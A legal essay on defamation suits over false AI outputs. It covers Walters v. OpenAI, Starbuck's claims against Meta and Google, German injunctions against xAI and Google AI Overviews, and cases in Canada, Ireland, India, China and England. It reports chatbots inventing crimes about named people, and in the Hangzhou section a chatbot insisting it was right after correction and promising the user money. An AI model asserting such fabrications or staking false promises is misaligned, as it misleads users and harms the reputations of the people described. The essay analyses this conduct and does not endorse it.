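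Riehl searched the web for the accusation and found nothing, and the case number belonged to another lawsuit. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation and the supposed plaintiff, who told him the story was made up. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary of the judgment, reports that Riehl knew within an hour and a half that the answer was false. He published nothing about it. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts again, but ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation.

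The parties disagreed about what Riehl believed during that hour and a half. OpenAI argued that he had recognized the error immediately. Walters quoted Riehl's testimony that he found the answers "very convincing" and was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". Both accounts have some support. Riehl saw at once that ChatGPT was not describing the complaint against Ferguson, but he testified that he wondered whether it had found a different, real lawsuit in non-public files.

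### The court's grounds

In January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case. Her order gave no reasons, as is common in state courts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. After the parties gathered evidence, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial if the important facts are not in genuine dispute. The judge granted it on 19 May 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* lists three reasons, each sufficient on its own: the answer had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters could not recover damages.

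The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as stating actual facts. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, she wrote in the order that this "alone is sufficient" for OpenAI to win. She relied on the general disclaimers, on ChatGPT's replies that it could not open the link and had no information from the period, and on Riehl's experience. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) adds that the judge cited an expert who thought Riehl's prompts and his decision to ignore the warnings had contributed to the error.

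This is the most debatable part of the judgment. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the order as saying that a user like Riehl would not have believed the answer "without attempting to verify it". But people verify a statement because they understand it as a claim that might be true. Riehl telephoned Gottlieb to find out whether his friend was an embezzler, and he would not have done that after reading a parody. On a motion for summary judgment, the court has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, so a jury arguably should have decided what to make of Riehl's suspicions.

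**Negligence.** Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters called no expert to contradict him. Instead, Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product known to invent facts. The judge answered that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for every mistake, however careful it had been.

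The ruling leaves room for a claimant with better evidence. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) advised the court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, on behalf of a New York University law clinic that supported neither side. Law360 reports that the clinic warned against giving AI companies immunity and suggested that they should be liable if the claimant can show a reasonable alternative design. In Riehl's case, such a design might have been as simple as software that recognizes a web address and declines to summarize the page when the model cannot open it.

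Goldman points out that if courts compare a company to the rest of its industry, OpenAI will probably always meet the standard, because it is so prominent that it more or less sets it, while smaller companies may not. A test based on alternative designs would partly avoid this problem, because the claimant could show that a precaution was cheap and effective even if no company had adopted it.

The judge held that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure and so had to prove actual malice. Walters commented on gun rights for a living, and by his own account his radio programme reached 1.2 million people every quarter of an hour. He objected that ChatGPT had accused him of embezzlement, and that there had been no controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented one. He argued that a defendant cannot turn someone into a public figure by making up a scandal.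 This is a serious objection, since otherwise any false accusation against an activist could count as part of the debate the activist takes part in. But it would not have saved his case, because he had not proved negligence either.

Walters also argued that OpenAI had shown reckless disregard for the truth. The company knew that ChatGPT produced falsehoods and constantly warned users about them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth. The judge required more than general awareness, and according to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), Walters needed evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that the particular answer Riehl received would probably be false.

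No OpenAI employee had seen the answer before Riehl did. Walters complained that if this shielded OpenAI from liability, companies could release a machine that defames people "with impunity because no person is involved". For public figures, this is largely true until someone tells the company about the falsehood, which is why Volokh's proposal relies on complaints.

The judge held that Walters could not recover damages. Walters had admitted in his deposition that the answer had not harmed him, and in text messages to friends he had celebrated the "massive publicity" the lawsuit brought him. He argued that the law should presume harm because the answer contained a criminal accusation against him, but the judge found that his admission rebutted any such presumption. He could not recover punitive damages because he had not proved actual malice and because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction,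 as Georgia's statute requires.

The missing retraction request therefore blocked only punitive damages, not the whole lawsuit. Walters said that asking would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth, OpenAI maintained that there was nothing to retract, and it was unclear how a company could retract something in a private chat. These are reasonable points about telling past readers, but a request would also have informed OpenAI of the error, which it first heard about from the lawsuit. Earlier notice might have made little difference here, since nobody could get ChatGPT to repeat the accusation. It matters much more for someone like Brian Hood, because ChatGPT gave several people the same false account of him.

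A private person might do better on damages than Walters. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed presumed and punitive damages without proof of actual malice for a false credit report sent to five subscribers, because the report did not concern a public matter. Walters compared his case to this one, but the judge considered the accusation against him a matter of public concern. A false answer about a plumber's debts, read by one customer, would be much closer to the credit report, though the plumber would still have to prove negligence.

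### Can a general warning prevent liability?

OpenAI argued that courts must take account of cautionary language and cited several cases in which such language had defeated a claim. A user who has read that any answer may be wrong and needs checking has no reason to rely on an unchecked answer. The warning is also hard to miss because it stays on the screen during the conversation. On this view, a chatbot's answer is a lead for the user to follow up, and a user who repeats it unchecked is responsible for the result.

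AEI defends this as good policy. Companies have an incentive to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists have an incentive to check what chatbots tell them. If a newspaper prints an invented accusation, its subject is more likely to win a case against the newspaper than against the AI company. That may be a fair division of responsibility when the user is a journalist. But it does not help an applicant whom a landlord rejects after asking a chatbot about her, because the landlord publishes nothing and she may never learn the reason.

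Walters replied that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by admitting that it may be untrue. He argued that the precedents OpenAI cited were different because they concerned opinions and predictions, such as an investor's view that an audit "should prove" fraud at a company. This distinction is incomplete, because the report in that case also carried a disclaimer about the accuracy of any information in it. But Georgia courts have held that a label does not settle the matter. In *Smith v. Stewart* (2008), a court held that calling a book a novel does not protect its author if readers could reasonably understand a passage as describing actual facts about a real person.

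The way companies sell chatbots also weakens the argument. Walters noted that OpenAI's own expert report presented ChatGPT as a research tool, and people use research tools to find facts. AEI explains that the preacher Jerry Falwell lost a libel claim over a magazine's parody of an advertisement because no reasonable reader would have taken it as factual. A chatbot's user expects most answers to be true, unlike a reader who recognizes a parody and disbelieves all of it.

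The same warning appears under every answer, so it may do little to lower a reader's confidence in any one of them. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's claims about people are wrong, which is near the top of the range OpenAI reported in 2025 for models with web access. A landlord who takes the warning seriously could still think an accusation of embezzlement is about 95% likely to be true, unless she knows that models get accusations wrong more often than other claims. She doesn't have to be certain to choose another tenant. Even Riehl suspected Walters for a while, though he had known him for years and could telephone the supposed plaintiff.

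The same figures make it difficult for a company to rely on its model's general unreliability in both parts of its defence. If the model is usually right, the company has no reason to think a particular answer is probably false, so there is no actual malice, but readers have good reason to believe the answer. If the model is usually wrong, readers should not believe the answer, but the company is knowingly distributing statements that are probably false. OpenAI could win on both points in Georgia because Riehl, unlike the company, had the real complaint in front of him and had just seen ChatGPT claim to read a page it had said it could not open.

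The judgment is therefore most convincing if it depends on these specific signs of error, but the court also relied on the general disclaimers, and lawyers have read the decision differently. The law firm Benesch takes it to mean that the disclaimer effectively refuted any claim that a reasonable reader would take the output as fact, and calls it a signal that courts are sceptical of such suits, at least for now. Goldman, who thought the lawsuit too weak to have been brought, observes that if disclaimers are sufficient, all litigation of this kind is moot. Tedone, writing in July 2026, considers the result hard to dispute on the facts of the case, but leaves open whether courts will keep giving disclaimers this much weight as people come to trust AI more and use it for everyday decisions.

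Newer cases may involve errors that are harder to notice. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026) describes what it counts as the eighth and ninth American libel claims over AI output. Both claims allege that a summary exaggerated the accusations in real published documents. A reader of such a summary might find a genuine case number and link, and would have to read the documents closely to discover the exaggeration.

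A more specific warning would deserve more legal weight because readers would know what to doubt. For example, a chatbot could label a sentence as unsourced or as possibly confusing two people with the same name. But software that can identify an unsupported accusation of crime can usually leave it out, so a claimant could cite the label as evidence that a safer design was available.

### *Starbuck v. Meta*

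Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, had a stronger case than Walters on several points. In August 2024 a motorcycle dealer posted a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, falsely connected him with the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck was at home in Tennessee that day. He told Meta the claim was false and asked for a correction. According to his complaint, the chatbot continued to make false statements about him for months, including that he had pleaded guilty to a crime. Meta eventually stopped the chatbot from answering written questions about him, but its voice feature repeated the accusation.

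Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025 and asked for more than $5 million. Unlike Walters, he could argue that the company had known about the falsehood while its product kept repeating it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologized publicly soon afterwards. The two sides settled in August 2025, before any court ruled on Meta's liability. Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political and ideological bias in its AI. The parties did not say whether Meta had paid him.

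A court could have awarded Starbuck damages, but it would have been very unlikely to order Meta to take his advice. American judges are reluctant even to forbid a defendant to repeat a statement, because the First Amendment disfavours restraints on future speech. In a settlement, the parties can agree on practical measures that a judge would not order, such as a named contact for new errors or regular tests of what the model says about the claimant. Starbuck also settled in a little over three months without having to prove actual malice, while Walters lost after almost two years.

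Much of this depended on Starbuck's bargaining power. He had a large online following and had already pressed several well-known companies into changing their policies. Someone less influential with the same evidence would be unlikely to get a public apology from a senior executive or an advisory role. The role also concerned political bias rather than invented crimes, so it gave other people no assurance that Meta AI would describe them accurately.

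The settlement included no finding that the statements were false and set no precedent for later claimants. Starbuck himself therefore could not cite it as precedent when he sued Google in October 2025, alleging that its AI had falsely accused him of sexual assault and of having a criminal record.

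## 2024 to 2026: German and other courts outside the United States

Mark Walters lost in Georgia partly because he could not show that OpenAI had been careless or that the false answer had harmed him. In Germany, a claimant who only wants a false statement stopped does not have to prove carelessness or harm. Since February 2024, German courts have applied this rule to a company database, a chatbot's post on a social network and an AI Overview that portrayed two publishers as swindlers. Four days after a Munich court decided the publishers' case, a Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews in a trademark dispute.

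### What a German court can order

The claim for an injunction comes from the German Civil Code. Section 823 protects people's rights against unlawful injury, and section 1004 lets owners stop others from interfering with their property. Courts have long combined the two to protect reputations. In its judgment of 28 May 2026, the Munich court LG München I repeated the basic rule that whoever causes the interference has to stop it, whether or not they were at fault. A claimant who wants damages has to prove both fault and a loss.

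Companies and associations can bring the same claim. Germany's constitution protects the free development of personality and extends basic rights to organizations where the nature of the right allows it. The courts have derived a corporate personality right from these provisions. It protects an organization's standing as an employer or a business, and gives companies some of the protection that individuals have under data-protection law.

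Judges weigh this right against the freedom of expression of whoever made the statement. A company normally has to tolerate true statements of fact, however damaging, but not false ones. Opinions have stronger protection because nobody can prove them true or false.

A typical case goes like this:

1. The claimant's lawyer writes to the company and demands a signed promise not to repeat the statement, with a penalty for each breach. Deleting the statement is not enough, because German courts infer from one violation that another may follow.
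2. If the company refuses, the claimant can ask for an interim injunction. At this stage they need only make the facts credible, for example with screenshots and sworn statements.
3. The court forbids the statement and threatens a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, or up to six months' detention of the managers.
4. If the statement reappears, the claimant can ask the court to impose the fine, which goes to the state.

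Fault does matter when a claimant asks for a fine. In a 2026 judgment against a company whose chatbot had made false claims, the higher regional court in Hamm threatened a fine for each "culpable" breach, according to the text published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Unlike a newspaper, an AI company cannot be sure of keeping a sentence from appearing again. If the accusation reappears despite all reasonable precautions, the company has a defence against the fine, although the injunction remains in force. Since German injunctions also cover new wordings with the same core meaning, a filter that catches only the original sentence would hardly be a reasonable precaution.

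A claimant who obtains an interim injunction must compensate the other side for its losses if a court later finds that the injunction was unjustified from the start, even if the claimant acted in good faith. This gives claimants a reason not to use the quick procedure against statements they know to be true.

### A company database and a post by Grok

The first of these cases involved a website that used software, not a chatbot, to turn notices from public registers into company profiles. The site wrongly reported that a company was about to be struck off the commercial register because it had no assets. The operator explained that the software had assigned a notice to the wrong company and that no employee had been involved. The operator deleted the entry but would not sign a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claim.

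The regional court in Kiel granted an injunction on 29 February 2024. It held that the operator had chosen to let software process the notices and was directly responsible for the result. *SR Legal Monitor Q4 2024* lists the decision under liability for "Incorrectly Programmed AI", but the error was much easier to fix than one in a language model because the operator could find and delete the one wrong database entry.

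The next case concerned Elon Musk's company xAI, which operates the chatbot Grok on X. On 6 August 2025, Grok's account posted a list of German institutions that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included the campaign organization Campact, with the comment that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact is funded by private donations, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*.

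Seven weeks later, LG Hamburg (2025) forbade the statement without holding a hearing. Because the statement was damaging in its context, xAI had to show that it was true. The company had an opportunity to respond but offered no evidence. The judges saw no reason why X's users would not take a chatbot's post as factual. They noted that Grok's answers included a claim to be based on facts, which would lead users to give them particular weight. They also held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on the account.

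The court dealt with the role of AI in only a few sentences. Its task was simple because the post was public, had a fixed web address and was still online on the day of the order, which made it more like a newspaper article than an answer in a private chat. After the decision, heise online asked Grok whether taxes funded Campact, and Grok correctly answered that they did not. One correct answer is little evidence that Grok will keep answering correctly, but the threat of a fine gives xAI a reason to make sure it does. The order was provisional, and xAI could still contest it.

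### Two publishers and another company's scams

The Munich case was harder because the text changed from one search to the next. The claimants were two related publishers. One sells the books and magazines of twelve imprints through an online shop, and the other publishes mainly on technology and history. When somebody typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". On 20 January 2026, searching for the name with that word produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. On 26 January, the same search produced an overview with similar accusations in different words.

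According to the overviews, the publishers lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid, often changed names and web addresses, failed to unlock digital content and ignored letters. According to one of them, the shop also sent invoices for company listings and "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that never took place. Both overviews ended with advice for victims.

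Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different company. The warning did not mention the publishers, and none of the other linked pages connected them with that company. The model had apparently merged the two businesses, much as Bing had merged the aviation writer Jeffery Battle with a convicted man of almost the same name.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter demanding a promise to stop, and emailed a copy. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still brought up an overview that was similar in important respects. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

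The overviews eventually changed to warn readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company that appeared in similar contexts. This was a better correction than blocking the shop's name, because it helped readers tell the two businesses apart. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning and argued that there was nothing left to forbid. But it had not signed a promise backed by a penalty, and even on its own account the old text might return. The court therefore granted the injunction on 28 May, almost four months after the letter.

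Google also did not accept that the disputed overviews had ever appeared. The publishers produced emails with copies of them and a printout of a full page of search results, and the judges found this sufficient. They also rejected Google's objection that the publishers had to specify the exact search terms, because the copies attached to the judgment showed clearly enough what Google was not to repeat. This would help someone misdescribed by a chatbot in a private conversation, since a copy saved by the person who asked might be enough to obtain an injunction.

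### Whose statement was it?

German law treats a person who makes a statement as interfering directly with the subject's rights. A search engine that helps people find the statement interferes at most indirectly, and under the BGH's 2018 ruling it has to act only when it learns of an obvious violation. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the Munich court treated Google as interfering directly because an AI Overview composes an answer instead of listing results.

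The judges first considered the form of the text. The software had answered the search with "Yes", listed the features of the supposed scam and added advice, all in its own words and in an order that did not come from the linked pages. Google had introduced the software, and only Google could influence its algorithms. But the judges gave more weight to the content. The overviews connected the publishers with another company and accused them of frequently changing their names, and no linked page made either claim.

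The invented claims are the more convincing reason to treat Google as the author, because an invented link between two companies has no other author. A test based on wording alone would make Google the author of everything it paraphrased, since even an accurate summary words things differently from its sources.

The Munich judges then asked whether the BGH's reasons for protecting search engines also applied to overviews. One reason was that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, but the judges said the ordinary list of links already makes it usable. Google also did not have to investigate other people's pages, since it could compare the overview with them. Google claimed at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but gave the court no evidence.

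Such a comparison would have worked well here. A program that searched the law firm's article for the publishers' names would have found nothing and could have withheld the accusation. Checking against sources helps with invented claims, garbled summaries and some confusions of names, but it does not catch a false claim repeated accurately from a source.

The court also distinguished the BGH's 2013 decision on autocomplete, in which Google had to act only after learning of a violation. An autocomplete suggestion completes the user's question, whereas an overview answers it. Google objected that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges compared people who use overviews to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and noted that an overview would be much less useful if users had to open every link.

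Finally, the Munich court reasoned that the publishers would have no adequate legal protection if Google had to react only to obvious violations. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations, and Google could refuse to act because the falsehood was not obvious. Volokh had made a similar point about American law in 2023. The court held Google directly responsible because it had not merely stored what somebody else wrote, and denied it the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts for the same reason.

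Two other European laws did not help the publishers. As companies, they could not rely on the General Data Protection Regulation. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation of AI systems, lets people complain to a market surveillance authority and leaves existing remedies in place, but parts of it did not yet apply. The publishers therefore won entirely under national rules much older than language models.

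### Bad reviews and the burden of proof

Google also argued that some of the accusations had a basis in fact. It submitted customer reviews and forum posts about subscriptions paid for but not received, unjustified payment reminders and unfriendly service. The court's response depended on the kind of statement.

The court classified the claim that the publishers were known for scams and dubious practices as an opinion with a factual core. An opinion does not have to be well founded, but this one rested mainly on the supposed connection with the other company, which the publishers had denied in a sworn statement and for which Google offered no evidence. The judges accepted that Google, although a foreign company, can invoke freedom of expression, but they gave that freedom little weight because the output of an algorithm does not express anyone's conviction and overviews are mainly a commercial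 product.

This reasoning makes an opinion easier to challenge when a model wrote it than when a journalist did. That seems fair when an opinion about one company was based on another company's misconduct. It could be too restrictive when the opinion is a reasonable assessment of accurate facts, since readers have an interest in such assessments even if no person formed them.

German law puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a factual claim that seriously damages a reputation. Google therefore had to show that the publishers ignored letters, withheld digital content, demanded payment twice and kept changing their names. Reviews by unknown users did not prove this. Google could not argue that it had only passed on the complaints, because the overview contained statements that did not appear in the reviews in that form.

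This part of the judgment is the most likely to suppress true information. A review site may display customers' complaints and need not check them until somebody reports a violation. If an AI Overview condenses the same complaints into the sentence "The company ignores letters", Google has to prove that this is true, although it cannot know what happened between the company and its customers. A firm that does ignore letters could therefore win an injunction. Google could reduce the risk by having its model attribute the claim, for example by writing that several reviewers complain of unanswered letters. Attribution may not always be enough, because German law also restricts spreading other people's false statements, and the Munich order covers both asserting and spreading.

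The court refused to forbid two of the ten statements that the first publisher listed. One was that the publisher worked with a particular debt-collection firm. The judges did not consider this damaging in itself, so the publisher had to disprove it, and its sworn statement did not mention the firm. The other was that the publisher sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. Neither overview contained those words. Readers might draw that conclusion, but the court held that it could not forbid an opinion that they form for themselves. Each publisher had to pay 10% of the court fees, and Google paid the rest.

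### Does Google have to act before anyone complains?

The judges raised the possibility that Google has to check an overview only after someone points out a possible violation. They left that question open because the publishers had complained by email and through the form, and even then Google had not compared the overview with its sources. But they decided that once someone complains, the duty to check is not limited to obvious violations.

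The open question of whether a company is responsible from the first answer or only after a complaint matters less for an injunction than for damages. German claimants seeking an injunction usually write to the other side first, because they may have to bear the costs if they go straight to court and the defendant immediately gives in. With damages, a person who loses a contract because of the first answer can at least argue that the system was carelessly designed if the company is responsible from the start, but goes uncompensated for that loss if responsibility begins with a complaint. The publishers did not ask for damages.

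The judgment also sets no deadline for dealing with complaints. Google's first substantive response, a request for information, came after 22 days. The overview still contained the fraud accusation against the publishers at least eight days after their letter. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Munich and Berlin decisions, concludes that switching off one answer will not satisfy a court, because the model may generate similar content again. A signed promise with a penalty would normally be enough, but a company will hesitate to give one if it cannot be sure what its model will generate.

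The injunction applies beyond Germany. Google had asked the court to limit it to German territory, but the judges declined, relying on European rules under which member states recognize each other's judgments.

### The perfume case in Berlin

On 1 June 2026 LG Berlin II (2026) ruled in Google's favour. A perfume company had objected to AI Overviews and to answers in Google's AI Mode, which lets users question the model directly. When users asked for "scent twins" of the company's branded perfumes, the software listed cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. The company wanted the court to stop Google from mentioning its brands in this way.

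Trademark law required the company to show that Google was using the brands in its own commercial communication. The judges thought a reasonably attentive user regards an AI Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. In their view, the many links make this clear, and Google does not need to distance itself from the text. They also found that Google does not determine the overview's content, because that depends on what other people have published and how well it matches the user's question.

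SKW Schwarz argue that the Berlin and Munich decisions are compatible. Both courts asked whether the text looked like search results or a statement by Google. The text in the Berlin case largely kept to the linked pages, while the text in the Munich case went beyond them and included advice. The outcomes are also compatible because a company may be responsible for a false sentence without using the brand names in it to promote its own business.

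The two descriptions of Google's product are still difficult to reconcile. The Munich judges thought that only Google could influence the algorithms and that readers would take the overview as an answer. The Berlin judges thought that Google had no decisive influence on the content and that readers would see a summary of other people's pages, even if the software did not expressly refer to its sources. AI companies will probably quote these passages in defamation cases.

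The Berlin account works for a faithful summary but does not explain the Munich overviews. They made a connection that nobody had published, so other people's publications cannot have determined it. The perfume company complained about the use of its brand names, not about invented misconduct. It also made clear that it was not accusing Google of failing to act after a notice, so the ruling gives no guidance on what Google must do when somebody reports a falsehood.

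The perfume company also relied on unfair-competition law and lost, because it does not compete with a search engine. The judges also did not think that Google was promoting a competitor, because it received no payment for mentioning the imitations in the text and had no part in selling them. Most companies that an AI Overview misdescribes, such as a plumber or a publisher of railway books, would face the same obstacle because they do not compete with Google.

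### Competition law in Frankfurt and Hamm

Antitrust law avoids this obstacle because a dominant company has duties towards businesses that do not compete with it. A group of doctors in Frankfurt relied on it to seek an injunction over an AI Overview about penis-enlargement surgery. The regional court dismissed the application on 10 September 2025 because it found the overview as a whole "ultimately not false", according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. But the judges thought it entirely possible that an objectively false overview could amount to unlawful obstruction by a dominant company.

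They were concerned about a loss of visitors, since users who find an answer in the overview may never open the website of a business that could have given them a better one. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes the ruling as opening a way for companies to take action against false AI texts under certain conditions. That way would be narrow, because it works only against a company with market power. If a small provider's chatbot accused a firm of fraud, the firm could not use it. The Frankfurt case also concerned the description of a medical procedure, not an accusation against the doctors.

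The Hamm case concerned false statements that were flattering. A chatbot belonging to the company Aesthetify described the doctors who ran the company as specialists in aesthetic treatments, a title that does not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued under unfair-competition law, and the company replied that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements. CMS's *Germany* reports that on 12 May 2026 the court held the company responsible and said it would be so even if it had programmed the chatbot only with correct data.

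This helps people who do not know which company built the model that made a false statement about them. If a recruitment agency's chatbot invents a conviction for an applicant, the applicant could argue that the agency is responsible for its own chatbot and leave the agency to settle matters with the developer. The comparison is not exact, because unfair-competition law deals with what businesses tell their customers, and an applicant would have to rely on the personality right instead.

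Google said it would appeal against the Munich judgment, which was not yet final (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). A spokesperson said the vast majority of its overviews provided accurate information. That may well be true, but being accurate in most cases is not a defence to a claim that does not depend on fault.

German interim proceedings end at the higher regional court, so the publishers' dispute could reach the BGH only after a full trial. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to the BGH, and the BGH's first case on responsibility for a chatbot's statements may therefore be the one about doctors' titles. Vetrugno sees the Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm decisions as converging on the same principle. They do point in a similar direction, but the Frankfurt court's remarks did not decide its case, and Vetrugno's list omits the Berlin ruling.

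### Canada, Ireland and India

Claimants in other countries have mostly asked for money. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google AI Overview falsely described him as a sex offender. The error was apparently a mix-up with another man who had the same surname. The First Nation apologized to MacIsaac, who sued Google for damages (*MacIsaac v. Google*).

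MacIsaac is in a better position than Walters. He can point to readers who believed the accusation and to an engagement he lost because of it, and Canadian law is more favourable to claimants. In *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that claimants have to prove only that the words were defamatory, referred to them and reached at least one other person. Courts then presume that the statement was false and caused harm, and a well-known musician does not have to prove actual malice.

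Google can still dispute that it published the accusation. In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the same court held that a person who merely links to a defamatory page does not publish what is on it. The decision would protect an ordinary list of search results, but it offers less protection for an overview, which puts the accusation on Google's own page, where people can read it without following a link.

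The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning brought a defamation claim in Ireland's High Court against Microsoft and BNN Breaking, a website that used AI to rewrite other outlets' reports. In 2023 Microsoft's news portal MSN had displayed his picture with a BNN Breaking article about an unnamed broadcaster facing trial over alleged sexual misconduct. Fanning had nothing to do with the case. His claim shows that a person can be misdescribed without a false sentence, since the text did not name him and only the picture linked him to the accusation. A filter that searches for a person's name would not have detected the error.

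Ireland's Defamation Act of 2009 offers remedies that might suit such cases better than damages. A court can order the publisher to print a correction and can prohibit further publication. A claimant who gives up damages can ask for a declaration that a statement is false and defamatory, without proving any loss. For somebody like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a declaration could be more useful than a payment, although it would draw attention to the accusation, as a published reply would.

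The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, asking for damages and an injunction. Its main complaint is that OpenAI used its reports without permission, but it also alleges that ChatGPT attributed invented stories to it. Such false attributions can harm an organization even if the stories don't accuse it of anything, because readers will blame it for the errors.

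### A false promise in China

The best-known Chinese ruling on a chatbot's false statements came in a lawsuit by a user named Liang. In 2025 he asked a chatbot about a university and received wrong information about one of its campuses. When he corrected the chatbot, it insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the chatbot's company there for 9,999 yuan.

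The court dismissed the claim. It held that a chatbot is not a legal person and that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. It treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault. The judges found that the company had displayed warnings and taken reasonable technical steps to improve accuracy, including retrieval. Liang had not shown that he suffered a loss.

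A person misdescribed by a chatbot would have better arguments than Liang, because they have not accepted the service's warnings and can rely on a right to reputation. China's Civil Code gives this right to both individuals and organizations. Anyone who can show that a report in a newspaper or online medium is inaccurate and damages their reputation may demand its correction or deletion. A court can also issue an order before the case is over, telling someone to stop violating such a right, if delay would cause harm that is difficult to repair. These rules are closer to the German ones than to the fault-based standard that the Hangzhou judges applied to a claim for money.

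### Obstacles in England

In English law, it is unsettled who publishes an AI-generated statement, and claimants must also show serious harm. For a company, the Defamation Act 2013 defines this as actual or likely serious financial loss. The Munich publishers did not have to show that they had lost any customers, but an English publisher would need sales figures or cancelled orders, which are hard to connect with answers the company never saw.

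English courts can award damages and forbid repetition. After a judgment for the claimant, they can also order the defendant to publish a summary of the decision. If the parties cannot agree on the wording, the court settles it and can give directions on where and when the summary appears. In a chatbot case, a judge could in principle require the company to send the summary to users who received the false answer, although no English court is known to have done so.

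A quick injunction is much harder to obtain in England than in Germany. Since *Bonnard v. Perryman* (1891), English judges have generally refused to forbid an alleged libel before trial if the defendant intends to prove it true, unless it is plainly false. The rule protects newspapers from claimants who want to stop a story before anyone has examined the evidence. The rule should be less of an obstacle when a model has invented a conviction, because an AI company with no source for the accusation can hardly tell the judge that it will prove it true.

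## American courts in 2026: what a company must do once it has been told

An American public figure who sues over a false answer has to prove actual malice. Mark Walters could not do this, partly because OpenAI first heard of the error from his lawsuit. In 2026, judges in Delaware and Illinois let two men who had complained to Google beforehand go ahead with libel claims. A third judge sent a Minnesota company's suit over lost contracts back to that state's courts. None of these judges has decided what a company must do after a complaint.

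### Starbuck's complaints to Google

Robby Starbuck, the activist who settled with Meta in August 2025, sued Google in Delaware that October. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the facts in the opinion are Starbuck's version, and no court has tested them.

Starbuck's complaints began with Bard, a chatbot that Google released for early access in March 2023. That December he learned that Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist and would supply arguments for executing him if asked. On 13 December he posted about it on X, tagged Google's chief executive and one of its chief scientists, and asked for a correction. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini. Starbuck posted again and tagged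 Jack Krawczyk, a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then followed his account. Two days later Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned.

The complaint is vague about the next year and a half. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 Starbuck wrote to Google again, and this time the letters reached its legal department. He is suing over 22 outputs, the first dated two days after the second letter and the last 17 October. Nine concern sexual assault, abuse or harassment, including the rape of a minor. Four place him at the Capitol riot of January 2021. Others mention an ex-wife who does not exist, a nanny who accused him of neglect, and a 2001 conviction for assault. According to the last output, he shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck says Google's AI also invented its sources. Google does not claim that any of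 the 22 is true.

A Google spokesperson said most of the allegations related to Bard's hallucinations, which the company had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. That conflicts with the opinion, which lists only outputs from 2025. Bard's earlier statements matter only as evidence of what Google knew.

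Google argued in its motion that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damages. It did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI output "can be defamatory", so the ruling settles neither issue.

### Who received the answers?

Publication requires someone other than Starbuck to have read the outputs. He alleged that they had reached his children and colleagues. He also described a woman who asked him whether the assault allegations were true, and another person who believed he had taken part in the riot. He named neither, and the judge held that he did not have to yet, though his lawyer conceded at the hearing that both would eventually have to testify.

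Starbuck's other evidence was chatbot output that, according to the complaint, gave 2,843,917 as the number of unique users who had received false statements about him from Google's AI. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he described as routinely wrong. Adams replied that a system can be wrong about Starbuck and still be right about the number of users. She thought it at least possible that the AI tracked its users, had counted them correctly and had not been manipulated. She then inferred that some of those users had received some of the 22 outputs.

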